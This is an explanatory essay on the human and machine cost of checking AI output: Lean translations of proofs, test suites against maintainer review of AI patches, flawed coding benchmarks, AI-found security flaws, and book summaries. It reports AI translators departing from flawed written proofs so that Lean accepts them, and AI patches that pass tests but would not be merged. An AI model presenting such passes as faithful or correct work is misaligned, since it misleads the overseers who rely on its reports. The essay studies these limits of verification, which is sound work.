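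Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* that a machine-checked proof doesn't show that the paper it was translated from is right. Their simplest example needs only school algebra. The claim is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a bad proof, which factorises the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and says that both factors are nonnegative. The factorisation is wrong, because at x = 0 the polynomial is 1 and the product is −1. The claim about the factors is also wrong, because x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1. When they asked ChatGPT to translate this argument into Lean, it returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it even though the written proof was wrong.

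This happens because AI systems usually translate a written proof by drafting a Lean proof, running the checker, and revising the draft until Lean accepts it. Nothing in that loop tests whether the Lean proof follows the written one. If the written proof contains an error, the system can succeed only by departing from it.

Bastounis and colleagues then compared parts of OpenAI's paper with the Lean code. Lemma 8.6 concerns an operation that undoes a derivative taken in one fixed direction. The lemma bounds the first m derivatives of the result in terms of the original function's derivatives. The bound requires m + 4 of those derivatives in the paper and m + 5 in the corresponding Lean theorem.

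The difference comes from how each proof shows that an infinite sum is finite. Both proofs split the function into waves, each labelled by a point k on a two-dimensional grid. Taking m derivatives of the result multiplies the size of each wave by up to |k|^m, and undoing the derivative can multiply it by roughly one further power of |k|. If the original function has m + 4 derivatives, its waves shrink at least as fast as 1/|k|^(m+4), so the terms of the sum shrink at least about as fast as 1/|k|³. On a two-dimensional grid, any power above 2 gives a finite total, so m + 4 derivatives are enough. The Lean proof uses a ready-made result that works with 1/|k|⁴, so it needs one more derivative.

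The Lean theorem is weaker than the paper's estimate, so it doesn't confirm the estimate, but it doesn't cast doubt on it either. The paper's own count works, given the earlier bound it relies on, and the functions here are smooth, meaning they have derivatives of every order. The second mismatch, in the bound on the effect of fluid pressure (inequality (10.19) in the paper), is more substantial. The paper's bound depends on one measure of the velocity, while the Lean version also depends on a second measure and is proved by a different argument.

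Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. Hansen told the Hindustan Times much the same (*OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, 2026). OpenAI responded that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, the kernel has checked one of them, and people still have to referee the other.

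The researchers describe manually comparing the written proof with the Lean code as delicate and highly time-consuming, although ChatGPT took only a little over three minutes to describe each mismatch once they had pointed it to the right place. If a paper contains 300 lemmas and numbered estimates, and an analyst who reads Lean needs half an hour to compare each with the code, the comparison takes 150 hours. The same person might need a morning to confirm that the final theorem is the right one. The full comparison would show only whether the two proofs correspond, and a mismatch may be as harmless as the one in Lemma 8.6.

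### Does undecidability rule out faithful translation?

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI system can translate mathematical prose faithfully in every case. Their argument starts from a number that may not exist. It uses a polynomial equation in n and several other unknowns, with whole-number coefficients. Let N be the smallest natural number n for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers, and let r = 1/(N + 1). The statement to translate is that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

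If N exists, the statement is trivially true. If the equation has a solution for every n, there is no N, r refers to nothing, and a faithful translator should decline to translate the statement. When there are nine or more other unknowns, no program can decide for every such polynomial which case applies. This would hold even for a program that could consult a solution to the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved no program can answer in general. The researchers extend the argument to conclude that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem.

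Lean doesn't catch the error either. For example, the equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0 has a solution for every n, namely x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so N doesn't exist. But Lean's function that finds the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. A translation that uses this function makes N equal to 0 and r equal to 1, and Lean accepts the identity.

The undecidability result concerns a translator that must be right about every polynomial on an infinite list. It sets no minimum time for reading one particular statement. For example, anyone can see within seconds that x₁ + x₂ − n = 0 always has a solution. For a harder polynomial, a translator could add the condition "if N exists" and ask the author whether that is what they meant. The result also applies to any human referee who follows a fixed procedure, yet referees have worked with the same ambiguous language for centuries.

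The result rules out a program that translates all mathematical prose, never makes a mistake and never needs to ask for help. That matters to anyone who wants to remove people from the process altogether, but it has little bearing on the four hours a number theorist might spend on Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis. The default value of 0 is a more practical concern, because a reader who doesn't know that Lean silently fills such gaps won't think to look for them. The condition "s is not 1" deals with one such gap.

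### Thousands of statements

Reading the statements takes longer when the claim covers a whole library. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing 45,000 declarations and around 500,000 lines of code that Lean accepted. Bastounis and colleagues recount that Lean users soon found many of the statements were wrong. Meta had claimed to have translated 56% of the target statements in one book, and Jack McCarthy reported that every one he could find contained a fatal error. Meta had checked whether the translations were faithful mainly by using other AI systems.

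A badly chosen intermediate definition does no harm in the Riemann proof, because only the final theorem counts. But every definition and theorem in a translated textbook is part of the claim, so each one needs checking. If an expert needs five minutes for each, 45,000 declarations take 3,750 hours, almost two years of full-time work.

People can sometimes avoid reading specifications one by one. The project lf-lean used AI to translate a textbook from Rocq (formerly Coq), another proof language, into Lean. Because both versions are formal, there is no ambiguous prose to interpret, and a program can generate the specification that each translation has to meet. People then check the generator instead of the individual specifications. If this takes 40 hours, it works out to 2.4 minutes per statement for a thousand statements, or about 14 seconds for ten thousand. The approach works because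 every translation has to meet the same requirement, which is to mean the same as the original. It helps less with proofs about new software, where somebody first has to decide what the program should do.

### When the claim is that we understand why

When the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the Riemann proof, no human understood it. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, said so at the time but called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct". Alpöge admitted he only partly understood it, according to srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a*.

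For some philosophers, this means that Alpöge's code is not a proof. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that people must be able to understand proofs and share them with each other. They concede that ordinary proofs leave gaps and often contain small mistakes, but argue that a mathematician can in principle check such a proof without taking anyone's word for it, and learns why the theorem is true. Xataka takes the opposite view, comparing the kernel to an auditor who can settle whether a company's accounts balance without knowing anything about its business.

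The two sides differ partly over what it means to check something for oneself. A person who runs nanoda on the Riemann proof doesn't have to trust Alpöge on any step, but does have to trust the people who wrote nanoda. Someone who accepts Masullo's manuscript because Conrad has examined it is trusting Conrad. Very few people could check either without trusting somebody. A kernel's acceptance is stronger evidence that the theorem is true than most referees' reports, as the Kepler panel's four years of refereeing suggest. De Toffoli and Duede have a stronger case about the ideas. Mathematicians have long valued proofs for methods they can use elsewhere, and a kernel's acceptance doesn't supply any.

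Fields Medalist Terence Tao divides mathematical work into five stages: generating a proof, verifying it, explaining it, digesting it as a community, and building it into theory and teaching. He thinks AI and Lean speed up generation and verification but can't complete the other three stages on their own. Superinteressante also quotes Tao as saying that machine-made proofs can lack a "penumbra" of insight that people pick up while looking for a proof themselves.

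Explanations of the Riemann proof still came quickly. On 22 November Michael Rubinstein, of the University of Waterloo, had a 265-page guide in which a central step still depended on 13 unproved assumptions. Root.cz reports that he has since set out the basic argument in 15 steps. One of its main ideas is to construct mathematical objects that must be divisible by very large numbers, even though other constraints keep them small. The conflict between these requirements leads to the exponent 1/2. On 25 November Luke Sernau of Anthropic and colleagues, working with Claude, published a 76,000-line version of the proof, which is 99.6% shorter. At ten lines a minute, reading it takes 127 hours instead of 29,000.

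A shorter proof is easier to study, but it doesn't show that a person understands the argument. Shortening a proof used to be good evidence of understanding, because only someone who had grasped the argument could tell what to leave out. Claude helped shorten this proof within five days, before mathematicians had fully understood it.

The same caution applies to versions of the proof in ordinary language, which readers have to check as they would any other paper, even though the theorem itself is no longer in doubt. One project has published a 1,687-page account, and the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki has prepared another of 1,155 pages. AI wrote much of the text, and no one has yet completed an independent human review of either account. Bastounis and colleagues point out that a translation from Lean into prose can be as unfaithful as one from prose into Lean.

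How long this takes depends heavily on the reader. In October OpenAI published a 49-page proof of a quasi-Riemann hypothesis. According to *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (kwnorton, 2026), the strongest version keeps the real parts of the nontrivial zeros between 1/8 and 7/8 instead of placing them all at 1/2. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University called OpenAI's papers on it "horribly written", and within weeks he reported condensing the argument to half a page. He had helped develop techniques the work drew on. A reader without that background may well find the half page harder to follow than the 49-page proof.

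## What do passing tests show about a piece of code?

Most software has no formal proof, so programmers check it mainly by running it on examples. AI developers often score model-written code the same way. A unit test is a small program that runs one piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected answer, and a test suite is a collection of these tests. Running a suite takes a computer seconds or minutes and a person almost no time, but a pass shows less than people usually want to know.

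### A function that passes its tests

This Python function should report whether a year is a leap year. The percent sign gives the remainder after division, so the function returns "true" if 4 divides the year exactly. Each "assert" line stops the program with an error if the statement after it is false.

```python
def is_leap_year(year):
    return year % 4 == 0

def test_is_leap_year():
    assert is_leap_year(2024)
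    assert not is_leap_year(2023)
    assert is_leap_year(2000)
```

The leap-year function passes all its tests, but it is wrong. In the Gregorian calendar, a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, so 2000 was a leap year and 2100 won't be. The function returns "true" for both. The last test doesn't catch the error because it uses a century year that the simple divisible-by-4 rule gets right.

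Testing more years may not help. The function is correct for every year from 1901 to 2099, so testing all 199 of them will find no errors. It gets three years wrong in every 400, so 100 years picked at random from a long period have about a 53% chance of including a wrong one. A programmer who knows the century rule needs only one test, for 1900 or 2100.

A programmer or AI system that doesn't know the rule could add a test that expects "true" for 2100. The faulty function would pass that test, and a correct one would fail it.

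### Three claims about one patch

Suppose someone submits the function to an open-source project as a patch, a proposed change to the code. The maintainers, who decide which patches to merge into the project, can ask whether the patch passes its tests, whether it behaves correctly on all inputs, and whether they should merge it. Adding the century rule would make the function correct, but the maintainers might still reject the patch because Python's standard library already includes a leap-year function, and a second one would be more code to maintain for no benefit.

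The entries below are rough and illustrative, for a small patch to an established project.

| Claim | Compute | Human time | Expertise | Setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It passes these tests | 5 minutes | Seconds | Ability to run a command | Somebody who knows what the code should do writes the tests |
| It behaves correctly on all inputs | Little for checking a proof, usually far too much for testing every input | An hour or more to read the specification | Knowledge of the problem and of the proof language | Somebody writes the specification, and a person or an AI system writes the proof |
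| A maintainer should merge it | Little | 30 minutes | Familiarity with the project | The maintainer has spent months or years learning the project |

Spread over 1,000 patches, a test suite that takes four hours to write costs about 14 seconds of a programmer's time per patch.

Testing can occasionally establish the second claim. Leap years repeat in a 400-year pattern, and so do the function's answers, so testing 400 consecutive years shows whether it is right for every year. Most code has no such shortcut. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion a second would take about 10²² years.

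### Tests that reject working code

SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, tests whether AI models can fix real problems in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, but not the tests used for grading. Some of those tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, while others check that the rest of the project still works. In 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Choosing those 500 took about 5,100 expert reviews.

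Many flawed tests still made it into SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%).

In 49 of the problems, the tests required details of the fix that the description did not mention. One suite imports a function named get_annotation, so a working fix that gives the function another name fails with an import error. In another 26, the tests checked for behaviour that the description did not cover. The description of one problem in SymPy, a mathematics library, covers a single bug, but its tests come from a patch that fixed three. Models often fixed the described bug but failed on the other two.

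The 59.4% overstates how common such flaws are in the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that were difficult for o3. But even if the other 362 problems were all sound, 16% of the benchmark would be flawed.

A pass could also mislead. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible to solve from the description. One problem's tests required a parameter called edit_only, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. The patch may have been fine, but the pass was poor evidence that the model could work out a fix on its own.

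OpenAI advised developers to use another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. Five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken. A parallel review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks. OpenAI now estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

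The two reviews differed most over tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. False acceptances are easy to miss because no test fails, whereas a false rejection leaves an error message to investigate.

### Patches that pass and maintainers who say no

METR, which measures what AI systems can do, has twice compared test results with human review. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours each on average. The agent's code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's patches, including four that had passed, and judged none ready to merge.

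None of the four passing patches included adequate tests. Three had missing or substandard documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one didn't do its main job correctly. METR estimated that making the four ready to merge would take an average of 26 minutes each, a third of the time the developers had needed to do the work themselves. The sample is tiny, and the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers.

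METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) is stronger evidence. A PR, or pull request, is a patch submitted for review. Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written patches without being told who or what wrote them. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 and covered 95 problems. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human developers that the projects had merged years earlier.

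The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human patches. Standards may have changed since the original merges, or maintainers may disagree with one another, so a single maintainer's rejection is a noisy measurement. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scores 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, scores based on the maintainers' decisions were 24 percentage points below the test scores with the adjustment and 35 points below without it.

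The difference also depended on the project. It was 18 points for scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and 43 for pytest, a tool for running tests.

Some rejected patches didn't solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. These faults varied by model, and METR found that Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mostly in code quality. Models have advanced a lot since then, so the figure of one half may well be out of date. The agents also had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise a patch after a maintainer objects.

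METR looked for false rejections too, by having maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests. The patches covered 27 problems, and the maintainers found a valid patch for only one problem. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but with a sample of 27 problems, the true rate could be as high as 19%. METR also didn't choose the patches at random, and OpenAI deliberately looked where models had failed.

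The choice of checker greatly affects estimates of what a model can do. When judged by the tests, Claude 4.5 Sonnet had an even chance of completing a task that takes a person about 50 minutes. That figure fell to about 8 minutes when maintainers judged the work instead. METR warns that such estimates are unstable because most tasks in the benchmark take similar amounts of time, but it considers the large difference between them solid.

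### Writing a maintainer's judgement into a grader

FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, is meant to automate the maintainer's decision. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 of the projects' developers wrote the tasks and the grading criteria, spending over 40 hours on each task.

| Property | How the grader checks it |
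|---|---|
| The patch solves the problem | It runs tests. For complex tasks, a language model first adapts them to the names and wording in the patch |
| Existing features still work, and the code builds and follows formatting rules | It runs the project's own commands |
| The patch includes useful tests | It runs those tests on the old code, where they should fail |
| The patch changes only what it needs to | It limits the files and lines that may change, and a language model sometimes judges the changes too |
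| The code is well written | A language model compares it with a criterion in plain English |

Some criteria are "blockers", which cover faults that would stop a maintainer from merging the patch, and a patch that fails any of them scores zero. Each task's writer checks the grader for false acceptances by trying to get a deliberately bad solution past it, and for false rejections by writing a valid solution that differs from the expected one. Lu and colleagues report a false-acceptance rate 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's.

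One task asks for a helper called LOG_WARNING that prints every warning in a C++ program. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the helper and the rest directly to the error output. Users would see the same text as with the expected solution, but the patch still fails a blocking requirement. If somebody later changed the helper to write warnings to a file, the file would contain only the first line of each warning.

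Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks and 43% more blockers. Some of the blockers test thoroughness, such as whether a model asked to fix a bug in one place also fixes it in similar code nearby. Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch with 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous version of the benchmark. Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. These scores are not the share of patches that maintainers would merge, because a patch that clears every blocker can still lose marks for style. At least 45.5% of Opus 5.5's patches must therefore have cleared every blocker.

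Cognition's reviewers also examined the human-written fixes that the projects had merged, and often found subtle faults in them. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution now differs from the original patch. One automated audit found a security vulnerability in a project's existing code. A maintainer's approval therefore doesn't show that code is correct.

FrontierCode moves the maintainers' effort from reviewing patches to building the grader. The forty hours of setup would be enough for 80 half-hour reviews. Lu and colleagues ran each model five times at every level of reasoning effort, so a model with four levels produces 20 patches per task, and reviewing the patches from four such models would take as long as the setup. The grader gives Cognition a verdict on criteria that maintainers wrote in advance, some of which a language model applies, but a maintainer who read the patch might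 object to something that nobody had foreseen.

### Would more tests close the gap?

More tests would close part of this gap. Tests can detect any problem that shows up when the code runs, including wrong results, crashes, slowness, excessive memory use and damage to existing features. Other programs can inspect the text of the code to enforce formatting rules or limit patch size. Several of the faults METR found in 2025 were of this kind, and a project could reject such patches automatically.

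However, a test that only observes behaviour cannot distinguish between two programs that behave identically. Trying more inputs would not distinguish the two versions of LOG_WARNING, for example. METR's 2025 report gives another example, a function Claude wrote to split text without breaking up an emoji. The function sets a count to the length of a list plus one, then checks whether the count is zero. The count can never be zero, so the extra lines do nothing except make the code harder to understand.

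A tool could detect those dead lines, and somebody could write a rule against mixing LOG_WARNING with direct output. Such rules catch faults that someone has already thought of. Readability is harder to reduce to rules because it depends on who will read the code and what they already know. Whether a patch fits the project depends on the rest of the code and on plans that maintainers may never have written down, and no test of the patch can show whether they want the feature.

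Adding tests can also increase false rejections. The test that looked for get_annotation was stricter than necessary, and a suite with many such tests will reject more good patches. FrontierCode addresses this by having a language model adapt the tests, and it also uses language models to judge readability. The error rate then depends partly on the model doing the judging. Zhou and colleagues found, with an earlier generation of models, that such judges missed more mistakes when a stronger model had made them.

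### What a proof adds

A formal proof can cover every input at once. Lean is also a programming language, so people can write a program in it and prove theorems about that program. De Moura gives the example of lean-zip, for which a general-purpose AI system translated zlib, a widely used compression library, from C into Lean. The translation passed the library's test suite, and the system then proved that compressing data and decompressing the result returns the original data. The theorem holds at every compression level for any data smaller than 1,024³ bytes, about a gigabyte. The number of possible inputs below that limit has about 2.6 billion digits.

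A compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would satisfy the theorem, so the theorem alone doesn't show that the output is any smaller or that other programs can read it. Ordinary tests can check both properties on examples. The theorem also covers only compressed data that lean-zip produced itself, whereas an attacker would send the decompressor a file built to break it. Fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of random or malformed inputs, found faults in parts that the theorem did not cover.

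Proofs about software used to take too much work for most projects. According to a programmer's blog post, ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026), the team behind seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and implementation. For the post, the programmer wrote a decompressor for the Zstandard format in Lean. One of its functions builds a table for decoding data, and the format's specification supplies three sample tables for testing it. Language models proved four general properties of the function in about 20 minutes, including that every table it builds has the right size and that no entry refers to a position outside the table.

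Here too, the tests and the proof can each catch errors that the other misses. The theorem applies only when the function produces a table, so a function that never produced one would satisfy the theorem but immediately fail on the three samples. Neither check covers speed. The finished decompressor is ten times slower than the standard one, and a maintainer could reject it for that reason alone.

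Some projects prove theorems about a simplified version of a program and use tests to connect it to the real one. Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what, has a model in Lean and production code in Rust. De Moura reports that its developers run about 100 million random tests a night to check that the two agree. At 5 microseconds per test for the model and 7 for the Rust code, that takes 20 minutes of processor time. The developers don't have to write expected answers for the tests, because the model supplies them.

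As in mathematics, somebody still has to read the statement. For the Zstandard table, a reader needs to understand the four properties and know enough about the format to notice if a fifth is missing. This takes more expertise than running three samples, but perhaps less time than studying the code closely enough to be sure it works.

### A thousand patches

Suppose an AI system submits 1,000 patches to a project. Each patch takes 5 minutes of machine time to test and 30 minutes for a maintainer to review, so the full set takes about 83 machine-hours to test and 500 hours to review. With 83 machines, the tests finish in about an hour, but two maintainers who each have ten hours a week for reviews need 25 weeks.

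If 400 of the patches fail the tests, the maintainers save the 200 hours it would take to review them. In the table, all 1,000 pass, and the share that a maintainer would reject varies. The maintainers' decisions count as correct, although METR's results suggest that they aren't always.

| Share of passing patches that review would reject | Patches worth merging | Review time per patch worth merging | Bad patches merged if nobody reviews them |
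|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 33 minutes | 100 |
| 50% | 500 | 1 hour | 500 |
| 90% | 100 | 5 hours | 900 |

The machine time, total review time and 100% test pass rate are the same in every row. Someone who looks only at the test results can't tell whether the project is gaining 900 useful patches or 100.

Rejected patches may still be worth repairing. If each repair takes 26 minutes, as METR estimated for its four passing patches, review and repair together take 543 hours in the first row, 717 in the second and 890 in the third. Writing 1,000 patches by hand at 1.3 hours each would take 1,300 hours, plus review time. On these assumptions, the AI patches save human time even if maintainers reject nine in ten.

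The 26-minute figure is the weak point because it is a rough guess about a handful of patches. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI. Also, many contributors can write patches, but only a few people know the project well enough to review them. A plan that needs fewer hours in total can therefore still need more hours from maintainers than they have.

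### Crashes, vulnerabilities and repairs

Reports of security flaws are also only partly easy to check. If an AI system reports that an input crashes a program, anyone can run the program on that input to find out. Deciding whether the crash is a vulnerability takes more knowledge, because somebody has to work out whether an attacker could reach that code and what they would gain. Somebody also has to check whether the flaw is already known, and then repair it without breaking anything else.

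Anthropic's Project Glasswing has tested this process on a very large scale since April 2026, using Claude models to look for vulnerabilities in open-source software. By 2 November, Claude had produced 37,966 "candidates", which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as all distinct crashes and suspected vulnerabilities, counted before anyone assesses them.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) tracks these findings through Anthropic's public ledger, using a count by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. The ledger lists 7,349 findings. Removing 1,654 duplicates and 419 findings that Anthropic has withdrawn leaves 5,276. Anthropic has reported 4,866 of those to maintainers, who have not yet fixed them, and has yet to report another 193. The remaining 217 are marked as fixed.

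The 217 is too low as a count of repairs. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared Garrity's figures with Anthropic's dashboard, which counts 629 flaws that maintainers have patched, whether or not they replied to the report, or about 12% of the 5,087 findings it lists as reported. Maintainers have also had little time to fix the flaws reported recently. Still, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found that between 8 September and 2 November, Claude added 11,813 candidates while the number marked as fixed rose by 15. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has an interest in the comparison, but KIberblick confirmed the individual numbers.

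Anthropic also reports that outside security firms have reviewed 6,376 findings, about 17% of the total, and that 94.2% of those are true positives. Anthropic counts a bug as a true positive if the firm confirms it, even if the maintainers later decide that it lies outside what the project tries to defend against. The company considers the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact, though a slow one.

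Maintainers can reach very different conclusions. The project behind curl, a data transfer tool that runs on billions of devices, published 34 of the reports it had received from Anthropic. According to VulnCheck, its maintainers decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity, and had nine left to assess. They had therefore rejected 76% of the 25 they had assessed. This shows that confirming a bug does little to settle whether maintainers should treat it as a security problem. It doesn't refute the 94.2%, because one project may not be typical and a bug can be real without being a vulnerability.

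Suppose rerunning each of the 37,966 candidates takes a minute of machine time and assessing each takes a specialist two hours. The reruns would take 633 machine-hours, while the assessments would take one specialist about 76,000 hours, or 38 years of full-time work, not counting repairs.

Anthropic has run into this limit itself. In October it said it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws because it lacked people to validate them. It launched a scanner that lets maintainers request a search and assess the results themselves, and it has sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for everything. This gets reports out faster by shifting the assessment to maintainers, who also have to make the repairs. In May the company had already called the difficulty of fixing flaws, compared with finding them, a major challenge for cybersecurity, according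 to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026).

Checking reports before sending them spares the maintainers some of that work. KIberblick runs a much smaller AI-assisted search, cross-checks every finding and supplies evidence that the maintainer can reproduce. It has reported 120 findings in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of those findings. KIberblick reported this figure itself, and its projects may be easier to deal with than Anthropic's 680. Checking each finding also takes time, which limits how many it can send.

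After a repair, an automated test can confirm only that the original input no longer causes a crash. The same mistake may remain in similar code nearby, as in FrontierCode's thoroughness tests, and finding it takes someone who knows where else to look.

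## Why does checking a summary of a long document take so much human time?

A summary of a long document has no test suite, so a person or a model has to compare it with the original. The checker needs to confirm that the summary is faithful, meaning the document supports every sentence in it, and complete, meaning it leaves out nothing important. People can check faithfulness one sentence at a time, but they can't spot an omission without knowing the rest of the document.

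A person who reads 250 words a minute needs 400 minutes to read a 100,000-word book. Suppose a summary of the book makes 40 claims and cites a passage for each. If comparing a claim with its passage takes a minute, the person can check them all in 40 minutes, a tenth of the reading time. But if the summary leaves out the murder in chapter 30, checking the cited passages won't reveal the omission.

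A cited passage is a certificate for one claim in a summary, but nothing that short can show that the summary is complete, just as one valid colouring can't show that a longer one is impossible. Completeness also depends on who the summary is for. A 600-word summary leaves out more than 99% of the book's words, so someone has to decide what the summary's readers need to know.

### Shortcuts

Recursive summaries are one way to check part of a summary without reading the whole book. A model summarises short sections, then summarises groups of those summaries, and repeats this until only one is left. The times below are illustrative and assume that comparing a short section with its summary takes four minutes.

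| Shortcut | What the person does | Time | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | Compares all 40 claims with their passages | 40 minutes | Omissions, and anything elsewhere in the book that changes what a passage means |
| Sampling | Compares 20 of the 40 claims with their passages | 20 minutes | Omissions and the other 20 claims |
| Recursive summaries | Compares 10 of 200 sections with their summaries | 40 minutes | The other 190 sections, and every later round of summarising |

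### Citations

In *FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024), 14 annotators checked summaries of novels they had already read for pleasure. Five models summarised 26 books, all published in 2023 or 2024 and so unlikely to be in the models' training data. GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims. The annotators labelled each claim, explained their decision and quoted evidence where they could. An annotator took about 11 hours to check the five summaries of one book and was paid $200.

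Someone who already knew the book took about 5.4 minutes to check each claim. At that rate, checking 40 claims takes 3.6 hours, so one minute per claim is realistic only if the summary supplies the right passage.

Many claims can't be checked against a single passage. One annotator could tell immediately whether a claim such as "The book grapples with the scars of colonialism" was true, but struggled to find a quotation that proved it. Evidence against a claim can be just as hard to cite. The annotator rejected one summary's claim that a mother confronts the woman who sold her daughter's manuscript. The confrontation never happens, but no single page can show that. About half of the unfaithful claims took indirect reasoning to refute.

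A passage can also contain too little evidence to check a claim. Kim and colleagues tested how well GPT-4 Turbo identified unfaithful claims, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a judge misses unfaithful claims or flags faithful ones. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.26 when given only the annotators' quotations and 0.39 when given the whole book. The best judge, Claude 3 Opus with the whole book, scored 0.58.

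Claude 3 Opus wrote the most faithful summaries, with 91% of its claims rated faithful, but annotators complained of omissions in 52% of those summaries. Checking only the claims would have missed these omissions.

### Sampling

In *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) surveyed 162 papers on long summaries and found that 73% included no human evaluation of the summaries. They then hired freelancers to judge 120 summaries of science-fiction stories and biomedical papers, with three people judging each clause. On the stories, the standard deviation between annotators' scores was 6.8 points out of 100 when they judged clauses separately and 18.5 when they rated the whole summary.

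Judging only a random half of the clauses left the summaries in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.89, where 1 means an identical order. But it raised disagreement between annotators by 30–40%.

Sampling therefore works well for comparing many summaries but poorly for checking one. If one of a summary's 40 claims is false, a person who checks 20 at random has a 50% chance of finding it. Krishna and colleagues warn that sampling may work less well when errors are rare, though errors were common in summaries from 2023. A year later, annotators rated 2% of Claude 3 Opus's claims as unfaithful, fewer than one in 40.

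Sampling also saves little time if the person has to read the document anyway. For the 100,000-word book, reading it and checking all 40 claims takes 440 minutes, and checking half of them saves only 20 minutes. Krishna and colleagues tried to reduce the reading by automatically highlighting relevant passages. The median time per clause was 48 seconds with the highlights and 41 without, and accuracy was almost the same. The highlights did save time on the first five clauses, before the annotators had become familiar with the story. Asked whether the highlights alone would have been enough, three of five annotators said no and two said sometimes, for the stories.

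### Recursive summaries

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole books. A program split each book into about 200 sections of roughly 600 tokens (words or parts of words). The model summarised each section, then summarised those summaries in groups, usually reaching a single summary after four rounds. To train the model, people compared alternative summaries of the text it had received at a given step. For a section of the book, they took about 2.5 minutes to read the text and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries. Reading a full book and writing a summary took them over 13 hours, more than 50 times as long as a single step.

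Splitting the work doesn't reduce the total time. At 2.5 minutes each, reading all 200 sections takes 500 minutes, longer than the 400 minutes assumed for the whole book. The method saves time only if people skip some of the sections. But it lets many people share the work without any of them reading the whole book.

To judge the final summaries, Wu and colleagues still needed people who had read the books. Two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020. At 12 hours a book, that comes to 960 hours. They rated the full summaries lower than people had rated the individual steps, because errors accumulate. If each of four rounds of summarizing has a 90% chance of keeping an important detail, the detail has a 66% chance of reaching the final summary.

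People can't spot some errors by reading only one section of a document. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the heroine for her hand. The model wrote that he was proposing marriage, but the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wanted a dance. A person who saw only that section would have had no reason to object. An early clue in a mystery can also look trivial until the last chapter. Summaries can omit even central facts, as in one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* that never mentioned his presidency.

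### What a machine's verdict costs

The models in those studies are long out of date, and current ones can read a whole book at once. A 100,000-word book is about 133,000 tokens. *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.6. At those rates, reading the book costs 40 cents and writing 2,000 tokens of verdicts costs another 3 cents. Rereading the book for each of the 40 claims, the method that worked best in *FABLES*, would cost about $16 without a discount for repeated text. A person paid $20 an hour would cost $133 for the reading alone.

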